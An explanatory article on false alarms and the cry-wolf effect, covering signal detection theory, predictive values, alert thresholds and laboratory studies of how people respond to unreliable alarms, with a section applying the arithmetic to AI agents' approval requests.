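# False alarms, the cry-wolf effect and how people respond to automated alerts

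## What alerts do and what the cry-wolf effect is

An alert, or alarm, is a signal from an automated system that something may need a person's action. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, cockpit warning lights and the control panels of chemical plants all give alerts. None of these systems is right every time, and the people who live or work with one learn from experience how far to trust its signals. The cry-wolf effect is a drop in how often or how quickly people respond to alerts, caused by earlier false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts that a wolf is attacking the sheep.

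A smoke detector measures particles in the air and sounds a siren when the reading passes a set level, called the alert threshold. Burnt toast can push the reading past the threshold and cause a false alarm, while smoke from a slow fire behind a closed door may not raise it enough to sound the siren. There may or may not be a fire, and the siren may or may not sound, so there are four possible outcomes. The table names them and gives invented counts for a block of flats where smoke or steam reached the detectors 1,000 times over some years, ten of those times from a real fire.

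| | Real fire (10 cases) | No fire (990 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Siren sounds | Hit: 9 | False alarm: 99 |
| Siren stays silent | Miss: 1 | Correct rejection: 891 |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that trigger an alert. In the flats, it is 9 fires out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. Both rates describe the detectors, and an engineer could measure them on a test bench. The base rate, which describes the building, is the share of all cases reaching the system that are real problems. Here it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

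A resident in bed at night needs to know how likely a siren or a silence is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. The sirens sounded 108 times and 9 of those were fires, so the PPV is about 8%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are justified, which here is 891 out of 892, or 99.9%. Because fires are so rare, detectors that catch nine fires in ten and stay quiet in nine harmless cases out of ten can still be wrong more than nine times out of ten when they sound. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that experience gives people a more or less accurate picture of PPV and NPV, but not of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. That seems right for the flats, where residents remember sirens but have no reason to notice the 891 times steam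 drifted past a detector without setting it off.

### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

The flats have a false-alarm rate of 10%, yet 92% of their alarms are false. Writers use "false alarm rate" for both figures, which can seriously mislead readers. The same confusion occurs in weather forecasting, where people issue the warnings but the arithmetic is the same. The US National Weather Service divides false alarms by all warnings and calls the result the false alarm *ratio*. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings over a five-year period were false by that measure. The paper gives the formula for the ratio in a footnote but still uses "false alarm rate" elsewhere.

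Researchers often confuse the terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio". *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article by the same authors, which had used "rate" where it should have used "ratio". It also surveys articles that American Meteorological Society journals published between 2001 and 2007. Of the 26 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

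From here on, "false-alarm rate" means only the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. The share of alerts that are false is 100% minus the PPV, so with a PPV of 8%, 92% of alerts are false.

Someone also has to define what counts as danger. A tornado warning is officially false if no tornado forms. According to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, it is also false if nobody can confirm the tornado, or if the tornado strikes at a different place or time from the forecast. A family that watched the funnel pass a few miles outside the warning area may not consider that warning false. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, reserves the term "near miss" for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not, and reports that the public can sometimes find it difficult to tell near misses and false alarms apart.

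In one version of the cry-wolf fable, the boy is lying. In another, the wolf comes each time, but the noise of the villagers running to help scares it off before they see it, so they count true alarms as false. How people respond to the next alarm will depend on how many false alarms they think they have had, which may differ from the engineer's count.

### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alerting system when it sounds and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer named these two kinds of trust compliance and reliance. Compliance is taking the action an alert calls for when it sounds, and reliance is leaving the matter to the system while it is silent. Meyer suggested the distinction as a possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and three years later made it part of a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard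 warnings*. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, describe reliance as the degree to which people "dare to avoid taking precautions" when there is no alert. Relying on a silent system is risky because it may have missed something.

In Meyer's analysis, compliance, such as leaving the building when the siren sounds, should depend on the PPV, while reliance, such as sleeping on while it is silent, should depend on the NPV. A person can therefore lose one kind of trust and keep the other. Suppose a smoke detector hangs right above the toaster and goes off most mornings. The family stops complying and no longer checks for a fire when it sounds. But they still rely on the detector and sleep soundly while it is quiet, with good reason, because a detector that reacts to toast will very probably react to a fire.

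Suppose another detector has a weak sensor. It has never sounded for toast, but it also stayed silent when a wastepaper bin caught fire. If it ever sounds, the family will leave at once. When it is silent, they will still walk round the house sniffing for smoke before they go to bed. A reasonable person would show this compliance without reliance, but experiments disagree about how far real people separate the two.

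### Breznitz's claim, and three ways to read it

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the cry-wolf idea its first book-length treatment in *Cry Wolf* (1984), where he called it the "false alarm effect". Major and Atwood, in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*, note that writers often use the two names interchangeably. According to this idea, false alarms make a warning system less credible, so people are less ready to defend themselves when the danger does come. Nobody has to intend to deceive for this to happen, but people do have to remember the earlier false alarms. Embarrassment may also play a part. Mackie, drawing on Breznitz, writes that people who act on a warning and then see nothing happen can feel foolish for having believed it and feel that their preparations were wasted.

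Breznitz's claim combines several things that later researchers measure separately. People may respond to fewer alerts, respond more slowly, or trust the system less. Manzey and colleagues use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people leaving a good part of the alarms unanswered, while Lim and colleagues define it as distrust of weather warning systems.

People's trust in an alert, how often they respond and how quickly they respond are separate things, and one can change without the others. An office worker may think the fire alarm is worthless and still walk down the stairs every time because the rules require it. A nurse may answer every monitor alarm, but a minute later than before. Researchers can count and time responses, but they usually measure trust by asking people about it. Survey complaints about false alarms don't show that people have stopped taking shelter, so it is better to reserve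 "cry-wolf effect" for the drop in the frequency or speed of responses and to treat lost trust as one likely cause of it.

A "response" to an alert can mean several things. Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, divides what control-room operators do about an alarm into six stages: they observe it, accept it, analyse it, investigate the cause, correct the fault and monitor the result. Accepting usually means a physical action that acknowledges the alarm. The engineers told Stanton that they then decide fairly quickly whether to ignore the alarm, keep an eye on it, try a superficial fix or look into it properly. An operator who presses the acknowledge button within a second and does nothing more has responded very fast if the measure is acknowledgement, but has not responded if the measure is any later step. Many operators can also cross-check an alert against the underlying data to see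 whether it is true before they respond, so a slow response may be a careful one.

The cry-wolf effect is not necessarily a mistake. If 92% of the sirens in a building are false, and leaving means standing in the rain with small children, a resident who checks the corridor for smoke before leaving is behaving sensibly. Whether staying in bed would be sensible depends on the PPV and the consequences of each kind of error.

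### Tiredness and habituation

People also stop answering alerts for reasons unrelated to whether the alerts were true. Somebody who is tired at the end of a twelve-hour shift, or who has far too many alerts to deal with, will miss some and respond slowly to others even if every one is genuine. Another reason is habituation, the weakening of a reaction to a stimulus that keeps recurring. For example, people who move to a house beside a railway soon stop noticing the trains. A third is complacency, which Lim and colleagues use to mean the belief that a threat will not happen, which leads people to ignore it and not prepare. A long period without any warnings could presumably produce complacency.

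All of these look the same to an observer, who sees only a person not reacting to an alarm, but different things should restore the reaction. Rest should help a tired person. A new sound should help a habituated one, because habituation is largely specific to the stimulus. Neither should do much for a resident who has concluded that the detector is usually wrong, because a different siren will not change that belief. The remedy for that resident is a series of alarms that prove true.

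These causes tend to occur together, since a system with many false alarms usually has many alarms. When hospital staff speak of "alarm fatigue", they may mean any of them. Mackie's *Warning fatigue* (2014), a study of people in bushfire-prone parts of Australia, listed "over-warning" and "false alarms" separately among the five parts of warning fatigue, along with trust and credibility, scepticism, and helplessness. To show a cry-wolf effect in the strict sense, a researcher has to keep the number of alerts the same and change only how many of them are true. Finding fewer responses where there are more alarms doesn't distinguish the cry-wolf effect from the other two causes.

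### Alerts from AI agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions on its own to pursue a goal a person has set. It may edit files, run commands, send messages or buy things. An agent escalates when it stops and asks a person to decide something. An approval request is an escalation that asks the person to allow or refuse one proposed action, such as deleting a folder.

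The four outcomes also apply to an agent's requests for approval if "trouble" means an action that the person would refuse after looking at it properly. Asking before such an action is a hit, and going ahead without asking is a miss. If the action is harmless, stopping to ask is a false alarm and going ahead is a correct rejection.

A request can be a false alarm and still be justified. There may have been good grounds for doubt in the last example, since the folder might have held someone's only copy of a thesis. Mackie argues that a properly constructed hazard warning is not refuted when the danger fails to appear, just as buying fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns. "False alarm" means only that the person stopped what they were doing, looked, and found nothing wrong. If Breznitz's claim holds for approval requests, that experience causes the damage, however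 good the grounds for asking were.

The cry-wolf effect would look different with approval requests than with sirens. A resident can ignore a siren, but an agent waiting for approval can't take the action until someone answers. A person who has stopped taking the requests seriously can easily get rid of them by clicking "allow" without reading. Complying with an approval request therefore has to mean examining the action before deciding on it, and the number and speed of answers don't by themselves show whether the person did so.

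## How the threshold and the rarity of trouble determine the share of true alerts

The detectors in the block of flats caught nine fires out of ten and sounded 99 times for toast and steam. The owner could raise the alert threshold to prevent some of these false alarms, or buy better detectors. With signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, the owner can work out what either change would do. The share of true alarms also depends on how often fires break out, which neither change affects.

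### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory summarizes each case as one number, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, smells a little perfume, sees a vague outline, and combines these into one measure of the evidence that somebody is there. For a smoke detector, the number is the particle reading.

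The detector's reading varies even between cases of the same kind. The smoke from one pan fire goes straight to the detector, while most of the smoke from another goes out of the window. Over many cases, harmless events and fires each produce a distribution of readings, with fires giving higher readings on average. The standard version of the theory assumes that both distributions are bell curves of the same width.

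The two curves overlap because some harmless events look like dangerous ones. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), a guide to air traffic control alerts, describes aircraft approaching parallel runways on curved paths. For a while the two planes fly towards each other, and a computer that extends their current courses predicts a collision, although both are about to turn. The handbook calls the resulting alert a nuisance alarm and reserves "true false alarm" for an alert that sounds when nothing has crossed the threshold. Both are false alarms in the sense used here because neither needs a response.

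The system's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate instead. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the readings carry no information. The detectors in the flats, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, have a d′ of about 2.6.

The alert threshold is a cut through both curves, and the system raises an alert for every reading above it. The hit rate H is the part of the "trouble" curve that lies above the cut, and the false-alarm rate F is the part of the "harmless" curve that lies above it. If c is the position of the cut, in standard deviations above the average harmless case, then

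H = 1 − Φ(c − d′) and F = 1 − Φ(c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Moving the cut changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction. With a d′ of 2.5 and a cut halfway between the averages, at 1.25, the system misses 11% of real trouble and raises an alert for 11% of harmless cases. Moving the cut up to 2.0 lowers the false-alarm rate to 2% but raises the share of missed trouble to 31%. Lowering both error rates at once requires a better detector. With a d′ of 3.5 and the cut again halfway, both are 4%.

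People can often change a threshold just by turning a dial, whereas a better detector may not exist or may cost too much. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues note that people may have good reasons to change a threshold. A cook making a stir-fry may want a less sensitive smoke alarm for half an hour. In a children's intensive care unit, a single heart-rate threshold may produce far too many alarms for some patients, because small children's hearts beat faster than older children's.

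### The threshold that costs least

If moving the cut always swaps one kind of error for the other, the best position must depend on how bad each error is and how many chances there are to make it. Suppose the system has taken a reading and can either raise an alert or stay silent. If there is real trouble, an alert brings the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If there is none, an alert brings the cost of a false alarm and gives up the value of a correct rejection. On average, then, an alert is worth raising if

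(probability of trouble, given the reading) × (cost of a miss + value of a hit)

is greater than

(probability of no trouble, given the reading) × (cost of a false alarm + value of a correct rejection).

The system doesn't measure these probabilities directly, but Bayes' rule supplies them. The odds of trouble after a reading are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the reading. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "trouble" curve at that reading divided by the height of the "harmless" curve. At a ratio of 5, real trouble is five times as likely as a harmless event to produce that reading. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging it gives the likelihood ratio at which the system should start to raise alerts:

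best threshold = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm + value of a correct rejection)/(cost of a miss + value of a hit)

If the bell curves have equal width, the likelihood ratio always increases with the reading, so this threshold corresponds to a single cutoff reading, c = d′/2 + ln(best threshold)/d′.

The first fraction in the formula covers rarity. When one case in a hundred is real, this fraction equals 99, and the system should alert only on strong evidence. The second fraction covers the stakes. When a miss is a disaster and a false alarm is a nuisance, this fraction is tiny, and the system should alert even on weak evidence. Landy notes that in airport baggage screening, a false alarm leads to a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss could let a bomb onto a plane, but hardly any bags contain bombs. The stakes therefore call for a low threshold, but the rarity of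 bombs calls for a high one.

In a medical example in the National Academies' *Appendix D*, the rarity of the disease and the stakes almost cancel out. One person in ten has the disease, so the rarity fraction is 9. A false positive counts as a loss of 0.05 years, because surgery is risky for these people, and the corresponding figure for people with the disease is 0.5, so the stakes fraction is a tenth. The best threshold is the product of the two fractions, a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which is close to 1, where the evidence favours neither answer.

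In practice designers mostly look at the stakes. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, write that designers usually follow a fail-safe approach, keeping misses to a minimum, and that most systems are therefore prone to false alarms. If a missed fire can kill a family and a false alarm only wakes them, it is reasonable to accept many false alarms to catch one more fire. But a designer who considers only the stakes has in effect set the rarity fraction to 1, as if fires were as common as harmless events such as burnt toast. Botzer and colleagues list this as a known shortcut for setting thresholds, called Laplace's rule.

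Letting users set the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students run a simulated quality check in which an imperfect red or green signal was their only information about each product. The students knew how common faults were and the payoff for each outcome, and they could reset the signal's threshold after every ten products. A third of them also saw the PPV and NPV, and another third saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate. All three groups chose thresholds that differed from the optimum, though the students who saw the PPV and NPV came closest. This fits an older finding from detection experiments that people move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. In earlier work by Lehto and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people moved the threshold the wrong way about 30% of the time, yet performed almost as well as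 people whose system set the optimal threshold for them. So a badly placed threshold does not always reduce performance much, at least in a laboratory task.

### How the base rate sets the share of true alerts

The formulas for the PPV and NPV follow from counting. Out of N cases, pN are real trouble, and a share H of those trigger an alert, which makes pHN hits. The other (1 − p)N cases are harmless, and a share F of those trigger an alert, which makes (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the hits by all the alerts, N cancels out:

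PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The same count for the silences gives

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

These formulas don't depend on bell curves or on any other assumption about the evidence. The PPV is easier to grasp as odds:

true alerts : false alerts = p/(1 − p) × H/F

In the flats, the odds of a fire before the siren sounds are 1 to 99. The siren multiplies these odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 90%/10%, or 9. This gives odds of 9 to 99, or the same 8% chance as before. For half of the sirens to be true, the hit rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate, so detectors that catch 90% of fires could react to no more than 0.9% of harmless cases.

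For the same detector, the share of true alerts depends heavily on the base rate. Take the system with a d′ of 2.5 and the cut halfway. If half of all cases are real trouble, 89% of its alerts are true. If one case in ten is real, 48% are true. At one in a hundred the figure is 8%, and at one in a thousand it is below 1%. Over the same range, the NPV rises from 89% to 99.99%, so silence becomes more trustworthy as trouble becomes rarer. In the laboratory, Manzey and colleagues produced PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing only how often faults occurred. As the PPV rose, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

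Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this arithmetic to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers had already developed systems with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. The paper showed that the proportion of true alarms can be quite low even with these systems, because collisions are so rare among the situations the device has to judge. Drivers may therefore complain about a good device.

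This also explains how a system can do well in testing and still disappoint its users. Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, wrote for managers of US defence and homeland security programmes, whose developers report hit rates and false-alarm rates while operators experience the PPV, the share of alerts that are true. In her invented example, a scanner checks 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It detects 90 of those and also raises an alert for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 90 of its 590 alerts are true, a PPV of 15%.

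Cazares's remedy is to send the 590 suspicious items through a second, more expensive scanner. That scanner raises an alert for 88 of the 90 real threats and 25 of the 500 harmless items, so the PPV of the final alerts is 78%. She describes the expensive scanner as having a lower false-alarm rate, but 25 out of 500 is 5%, the same rate as the cheap scanner's. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the base rate, because threats make up about 15% of the items that reach the expensive scanner and 1% of those that reach the cheap one. The second scanner also misses two threats, in addition to the ten that the cheap scanner missed. The example assumes that a harmless item that set off the cheap scanner is no more likely than any other harmless item to set off the expensive one. If both scanners react to the same harmless materials, the improvement will be smaller.

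Real systems produce large shares of alerts that require no action. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a 2008 estimate for American air traffic control. In the airspace between airports, controllers did not need to intervene for 62% of the alerts about planes on conflicting courses, or for 91% of the alerts about planes flying too low. Near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. These figures include correct alerts as well as false alarms. Sometimes the controller has already noticed the danger and planned a solution, but the computer cannot detect that, so the alert sounds too late to be useful.

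### An illustration with 1,000 agent actions

The same calculation works for an AI agent deciding when to ask for approval. Suppose an agent is about to take 1,000 actions, and its user would refuse ten of them after a proper look. The agent gives each action a risk score, and the scores separate harmful from harmless actions with a d′ of 2.5. It asks for approval whenever the score is above a threshold. These numbers are invented for illustration, and a real agent's scores may not follow bell curves.

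| Cut | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV | The cut is best if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 9 | 1 | 105 | 8% | 99.9% | 99 times as much as a false alarm |
| 2.0 | 7 | 3 | 23 | 23.5% | 99.7% | 15 times as much |
| 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 55% | 99.4% | 2.6 times as much |

The counts are averages rounded to whole actions. The last column applies the threshold formula in reverse and leaves out any separate value for hits and correct rejections.

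At the lowest threshold, the user answers 114 requests to stop nine harmful actions. At the highest, more than half of the requests involve harmful actions, but there are only about eight requests, and the agent carries out six of the ten harmful actions without asking. The NPV stays above 99% even when the agent misses most of the harmful actions, because such actions are rare. A high NPV is therefore weak evidence that an agent asks often enough.

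The best cut depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an interruption takes a minute of the user's time, the lowest cut makes sense when a harmful action takes about an hour and forty minutes to put right, and the middle one when it takes fifteen minutes. Losing a database with no backup could easily be 1,000 times as bad as an interruption. The best cut would then be about 0.3. The agent would catch nearly all of the harmful actions, but it would also interrupt the user for about 370 harmless ones, and fewer than 3% of its requests would concern harmful actions.

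The example also shows how much worse an agent does when its designer forgets the base rate. Suppose a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the best cut is 2.0. A designer who considered only those stakes, and treated harmful and harmless actions as equally common, would put the cut near 0.2. The agent would catch nearly every harmful action, but it would raise about 430 false alarms instead of 23. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 15, the total loss would be about 430, compared with about 69 at the best cut and 150 for an agent that never asked.

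A better risk score would help more than moving the threshold. If d′ were 3.5, the agent could catch the same nine harmful actions with 12 false alarms instead of 105, and the share of true alerts (PPV) would rise from 8% to over 40%.

### What the formula leaves out

The threshold formula treats the base rate as fixed, but Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, observe that operators' actions affect how often the events that should trigger a warning occur. A skilled operator who prevents most faults makes real trouble rarer, so the same warning system can have a lower PPV for that operator than for a less skilled one.

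A more serious omission is that the formula gives every hit its full value, as if people always acted on alerts. Someone who ignores half of all alerts, true and false alike, gets half the benefit of the hits and half the harm of the false alarms. If the share ignored is the same at every threshold, the best threshold doesn't change, because the benefit and the harm shrink by the same factor. It changes if the share ignored depends on the threshold, which is what the cry-wolf effect would mean.

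In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated how much the best threshold for an alert could change if false alarms make people less likely to respond. They valued an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three lost sheep at $600. If the villagers always come, the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and he could be wrong up to nine times out of ten. Roulston and Smith then assumed that the villagers' chance of coming equals the boy's threshold, so they come 10% of the time if he shouts at 10% and 60% of the time if he waits for 60%. If all degrees of suspicion are also equally common, the best threshold rises to about 59%. They chose this relation between threshold and response for its simplicity, not from observation, and they describe the real relation as poorly understood. How far the best threshold should move in practice depends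 on how strongly people's responses fall when more alerts are false.

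## How often and how fast people answer alerts that are often false

Roulston and Smith had to assume how often the villagers would come when the boy was often wrong. Psychologists have measured this kind of response in the laboratory. They usually give a person a main task that needs steady attention and a stream of alerts to deal with at the same time. They decide in advance how many of the alerts will be true, then record how many the person answers and how quickly. In the simplest version, the person has only the alert and past experience of the system to judge by, like a resident who hears a siren but can't see outside.

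### Response times

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had people do a tracking task while a detector gave warnings of varying PPV. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick answers to the warnings, so the two tasks competed for attention. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and clearly slowed down at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

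At middle-to-low PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long, rather than increasing gradually, so an average would describe few of the responses. People seem to have either dropped the tracking task to deal with a warning or left the warning until later.

Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. If three warnings in four are false and a lapse in tracking costs money, it makes sense to finish what you are doing before you respond. The PPV at which people slowed down, between 0.25 and 0.39, therefore depends on that experiment's payoffs. People would presumably stay quick at lower PPVs if a late answer cost them more.

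### Probability matching

People can also leave alerts unanswered. For a doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) measured how often 138 undergraduates answered alarms while working on a demanding coordination task. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later reported the results in a journal article, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. With 25% true alarms, for example, such a student would answer about one alarm in four. The other 10% answered either every alarm or none.

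Psychologists call the first strategy probability matching, and they have seen it in many tasks that don't involve alarms. Suppose a lamp lights up on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30% of the time, in random order, and you win a coin for each correct guess. Always guessing "left" wins 70% of the coins. Someone who uses probability matching guesses "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time, and wins only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe matching as the extreme case of people's tendency to spread their choices even when this lowers the total reward. They write that research suggests this tendency is an instinctive response that people can sometimes overrule.

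Matching only approximately describes how people respond to alarms. According to Manzey and colleagues, the students in Bliss's experiment tended to answer somewhat more alarms than exact matching would require. Meyer's 2001 experiment, which led to the distinction between compliance and reliance, had a similar result. Participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to non-valid warnings until the end. They found the non-valid warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they had to judge.

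### An experiment with five levels of PPV

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in the first of their four experiments. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant and had two tasks. One was to keep the plant supplied by subtracting the amount of a chemical in stock from the amount required and ordering the difference. The other was to check quality at a checkpoint that about six containers passed each minute. A detector there showed a green light if the product seemed fine and a red light if it seemed faulty. The student had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it through, and could not inspect the contents.

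Every student had the same detector, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the base rate, assigning each student to a level at which 5%, 18%, 33%, 54% or 81% of the containers were faulty. These levels produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In a training round of 100 containers, a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. The students then estimated, mostly quite accurately, how often the detector had been right and wrong, and the experimenters told them the true figures. Two more rounds of 100 containers followed, without the buzzer. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order earned 1.5. Students were paid €7 plus up to €8 depending on their points.

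In the last round, the students answered only about 16% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and nearly all of them at 0.7 and 0.9, with the sharpest rise between 0.5 and 0.7. Too many alarms can't explain why responses fell at the low PPVs, because with this detector fewer faults also mean fewer alarms. It raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a PPV of 0.1, compared with about 72 at 0.9. The students also knew the exact figures, so the experiment doesn't show how much the false alarms alone would have affected responses.

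For PPVs from 0.1 to 0.5, the average response rate was close to the PPV, as probability matching would predict. But individual students used very different strategies. The table shows how many used each one in the last round. The split among the three lowest PPVs follows from the group sizes in the paper's statistical tests.

| PPV | Students | Ignored 90% or more of the alarms | Answered some and ignored others | Answered 90% or more |
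|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 35 students with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 used a mixed strategy, and three answered every alarm. The average response rates don't show this split. At a PPV of 0.1, the average was 16%, and about half of that came from the one student who answered every alarm. At a PPV of 0.3, the average was about one alarm in three, but nearly half of the students hardly ever responded.

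Those with a mixed strategy did not match their response rate exactly to the PPV either. They answered 20% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3 and 66% at 0.5. Manzey and colleagues treat the group at 0.3 as true matchers because its response rate did not differ significantly from the PPV. But the group had only five students, so the test could easily have missed a real difference, and its response rate was 17 percentage points above the PPV, compared with 16 for the group at 0.5. All three groups seem to have answered more alarms than they would have by matching.

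All-or-nothing responding was far more common here than in Bliss's experiment, with 35 of the 56 students doing it compared with about 10% of his participants. Part of the gap comes from the extreme PPVs, since a person who matches at 0.9 answers nearly every alert anyway. But at 0.3 and 0.5, where the two strategies are easy to tell apart, 11 of the 23 students still chose all or nothing. Bliss's later review of several of his own studies may help explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues report that, in the review, at most 12% of participants responded this way when they could check whether an alarm was true, but up to 52% did when they could not.

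At the three highest NPVs, where at least 86% of the green lights were right, every student left nearly all of them alone. At the lowest NPV, 0.41, most containers with a green light were faulty, and students could earn the most points by reworking every container. Only two of the ten students at that level treated nearly all the green lights as alarms.

### Ignoring alarms without distrusting them

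A natural explanation for these results is that false alarms destroy trust, and people then ignore a system they no longer trust. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this explanation in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, evidently with the same 56 students. Each student estimated the detector's PPV after the training round. The students also rated their trust in the alarms on a scale from "I barely trust the system" to "my trust is very strong".

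Response rates rose with the estimated PPV, with a correlation of 0.65. Trust, however, was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and somewhat higher at 0.1, although the students at 0.1 ignored far more alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the trust ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were. It is easier to guess whether an alarm is false when nine out of ten are false than when half are. They also tested whether the estimated PPV affected responses through trust and found no such effect.

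A single rating on one scale is a limited measure of trust, and the students could not learn how the detector worked, which might have given them other reasons to trust it. Still, the result is a reason not to infer distrust from unanswered alarms. Some of these students may have ignored the alarms because they worked out that doing so earned them more.

Students also overestimated a PPV of 0.1 and underestimated PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9. The experimenters corrected these estimates before the rounds that counted, so the overestimate probably doesn't explain why some students answered too many alarms when the PPV was low.

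### When ignoring every alarm is the best policy

To see why ignoring paid better, suppose that all alarms look alike and the person can't check any of them. Call the PPV q and the share of alarms the person answers r. Answering is correct when the alarm is true, and ignoring is correct when it is false, so the share of correct decisions is

r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q) = (1 − q) + r × (2q − 1).

If q is below 0.5, the last bracket is negative, so every additional answer lowers the expected number of correct decisions and the best r is zero. If q is above 0.5, the best r is one. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions in 100 alarms.

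| PPV | Ignore all | Match | Answer all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 82 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 58 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 58 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 82 | 90 |

Matching does worse than the better of two simple strategies, answering every alarm or answering none, at every PPV except 0.5, where the choice makes no difference. A person who matches at a PPV of 0.3 answers 30 of every 100 alarms without knowing which alarms are true. About 21 of the 30 they answer are false, and about 21 of the 30 true alarms go unanswered.

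Ignoring alarms in the experiment also helped by leaving more time for ordering chemicals. Students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less did send more correct orders than those whose alarms had higher PPVs. Manzey and colleagues therefore call it remarkable that 16 people kept answering some of the alarms. They suggest that these students were reluctant to do nothing during an alarm and hoped to catch some of the real faults by chance.

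Outside the laboratory, answering a few alarms can make more sense than it appears from the table. A person who never answers will not find out if somebody has repaired the detector or if real trouble has become more common, so an occasional answer works as a spot check. The students had no such reason to answer, because they got no feedback after individual decisions in the main rounds and the PPV never changed.

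The whole argument depends on both errors costing the same, as they did in the experiment. Suppose instead that a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm. By the same comparison of expected costs that sets the best alert threshold, answering is better whenever

q > 1/(1 + k).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, k is 1 and the dividing line is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the line falls to just under 0.05. Suppose there are 100 alarms with a PPV of 0.1, and each wasted response counts as 1 unit of harm. Ignoring every alarm misses ten real problems, for a total harm of 200. Answering every alarm wastes 90 responses, for a total of 90. Matching gives a total of 189, almost as much as ignoring everything, because the person misses nine of the ten real problems and also wastes nine responses. So the students' reasonable strategy would be a bad one in a building where missing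 a real fire can kill people.

If the designer of an alert system sets the threshold by correctly weighing the consequences of responding and not responding, including the time and trouble a response takes, then answering every alert is better on average than ignoring alerts, however low the PPV. Ignoring alerts becomes rational when the threshold is too low for the consequences that the person actually faces.

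The students at a PPV of 0.1 were in that position. If the detector's readings followed the standard bell curves, it raised an alarm at any likelihood ratio above about 0.73. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 5% of containers have faults, the threshold formula gives a best setting of 19. A detector with that setting would hardly ever have sounded, so the students who ignored every alarm were in effect correcting for a threshold that was set too low.

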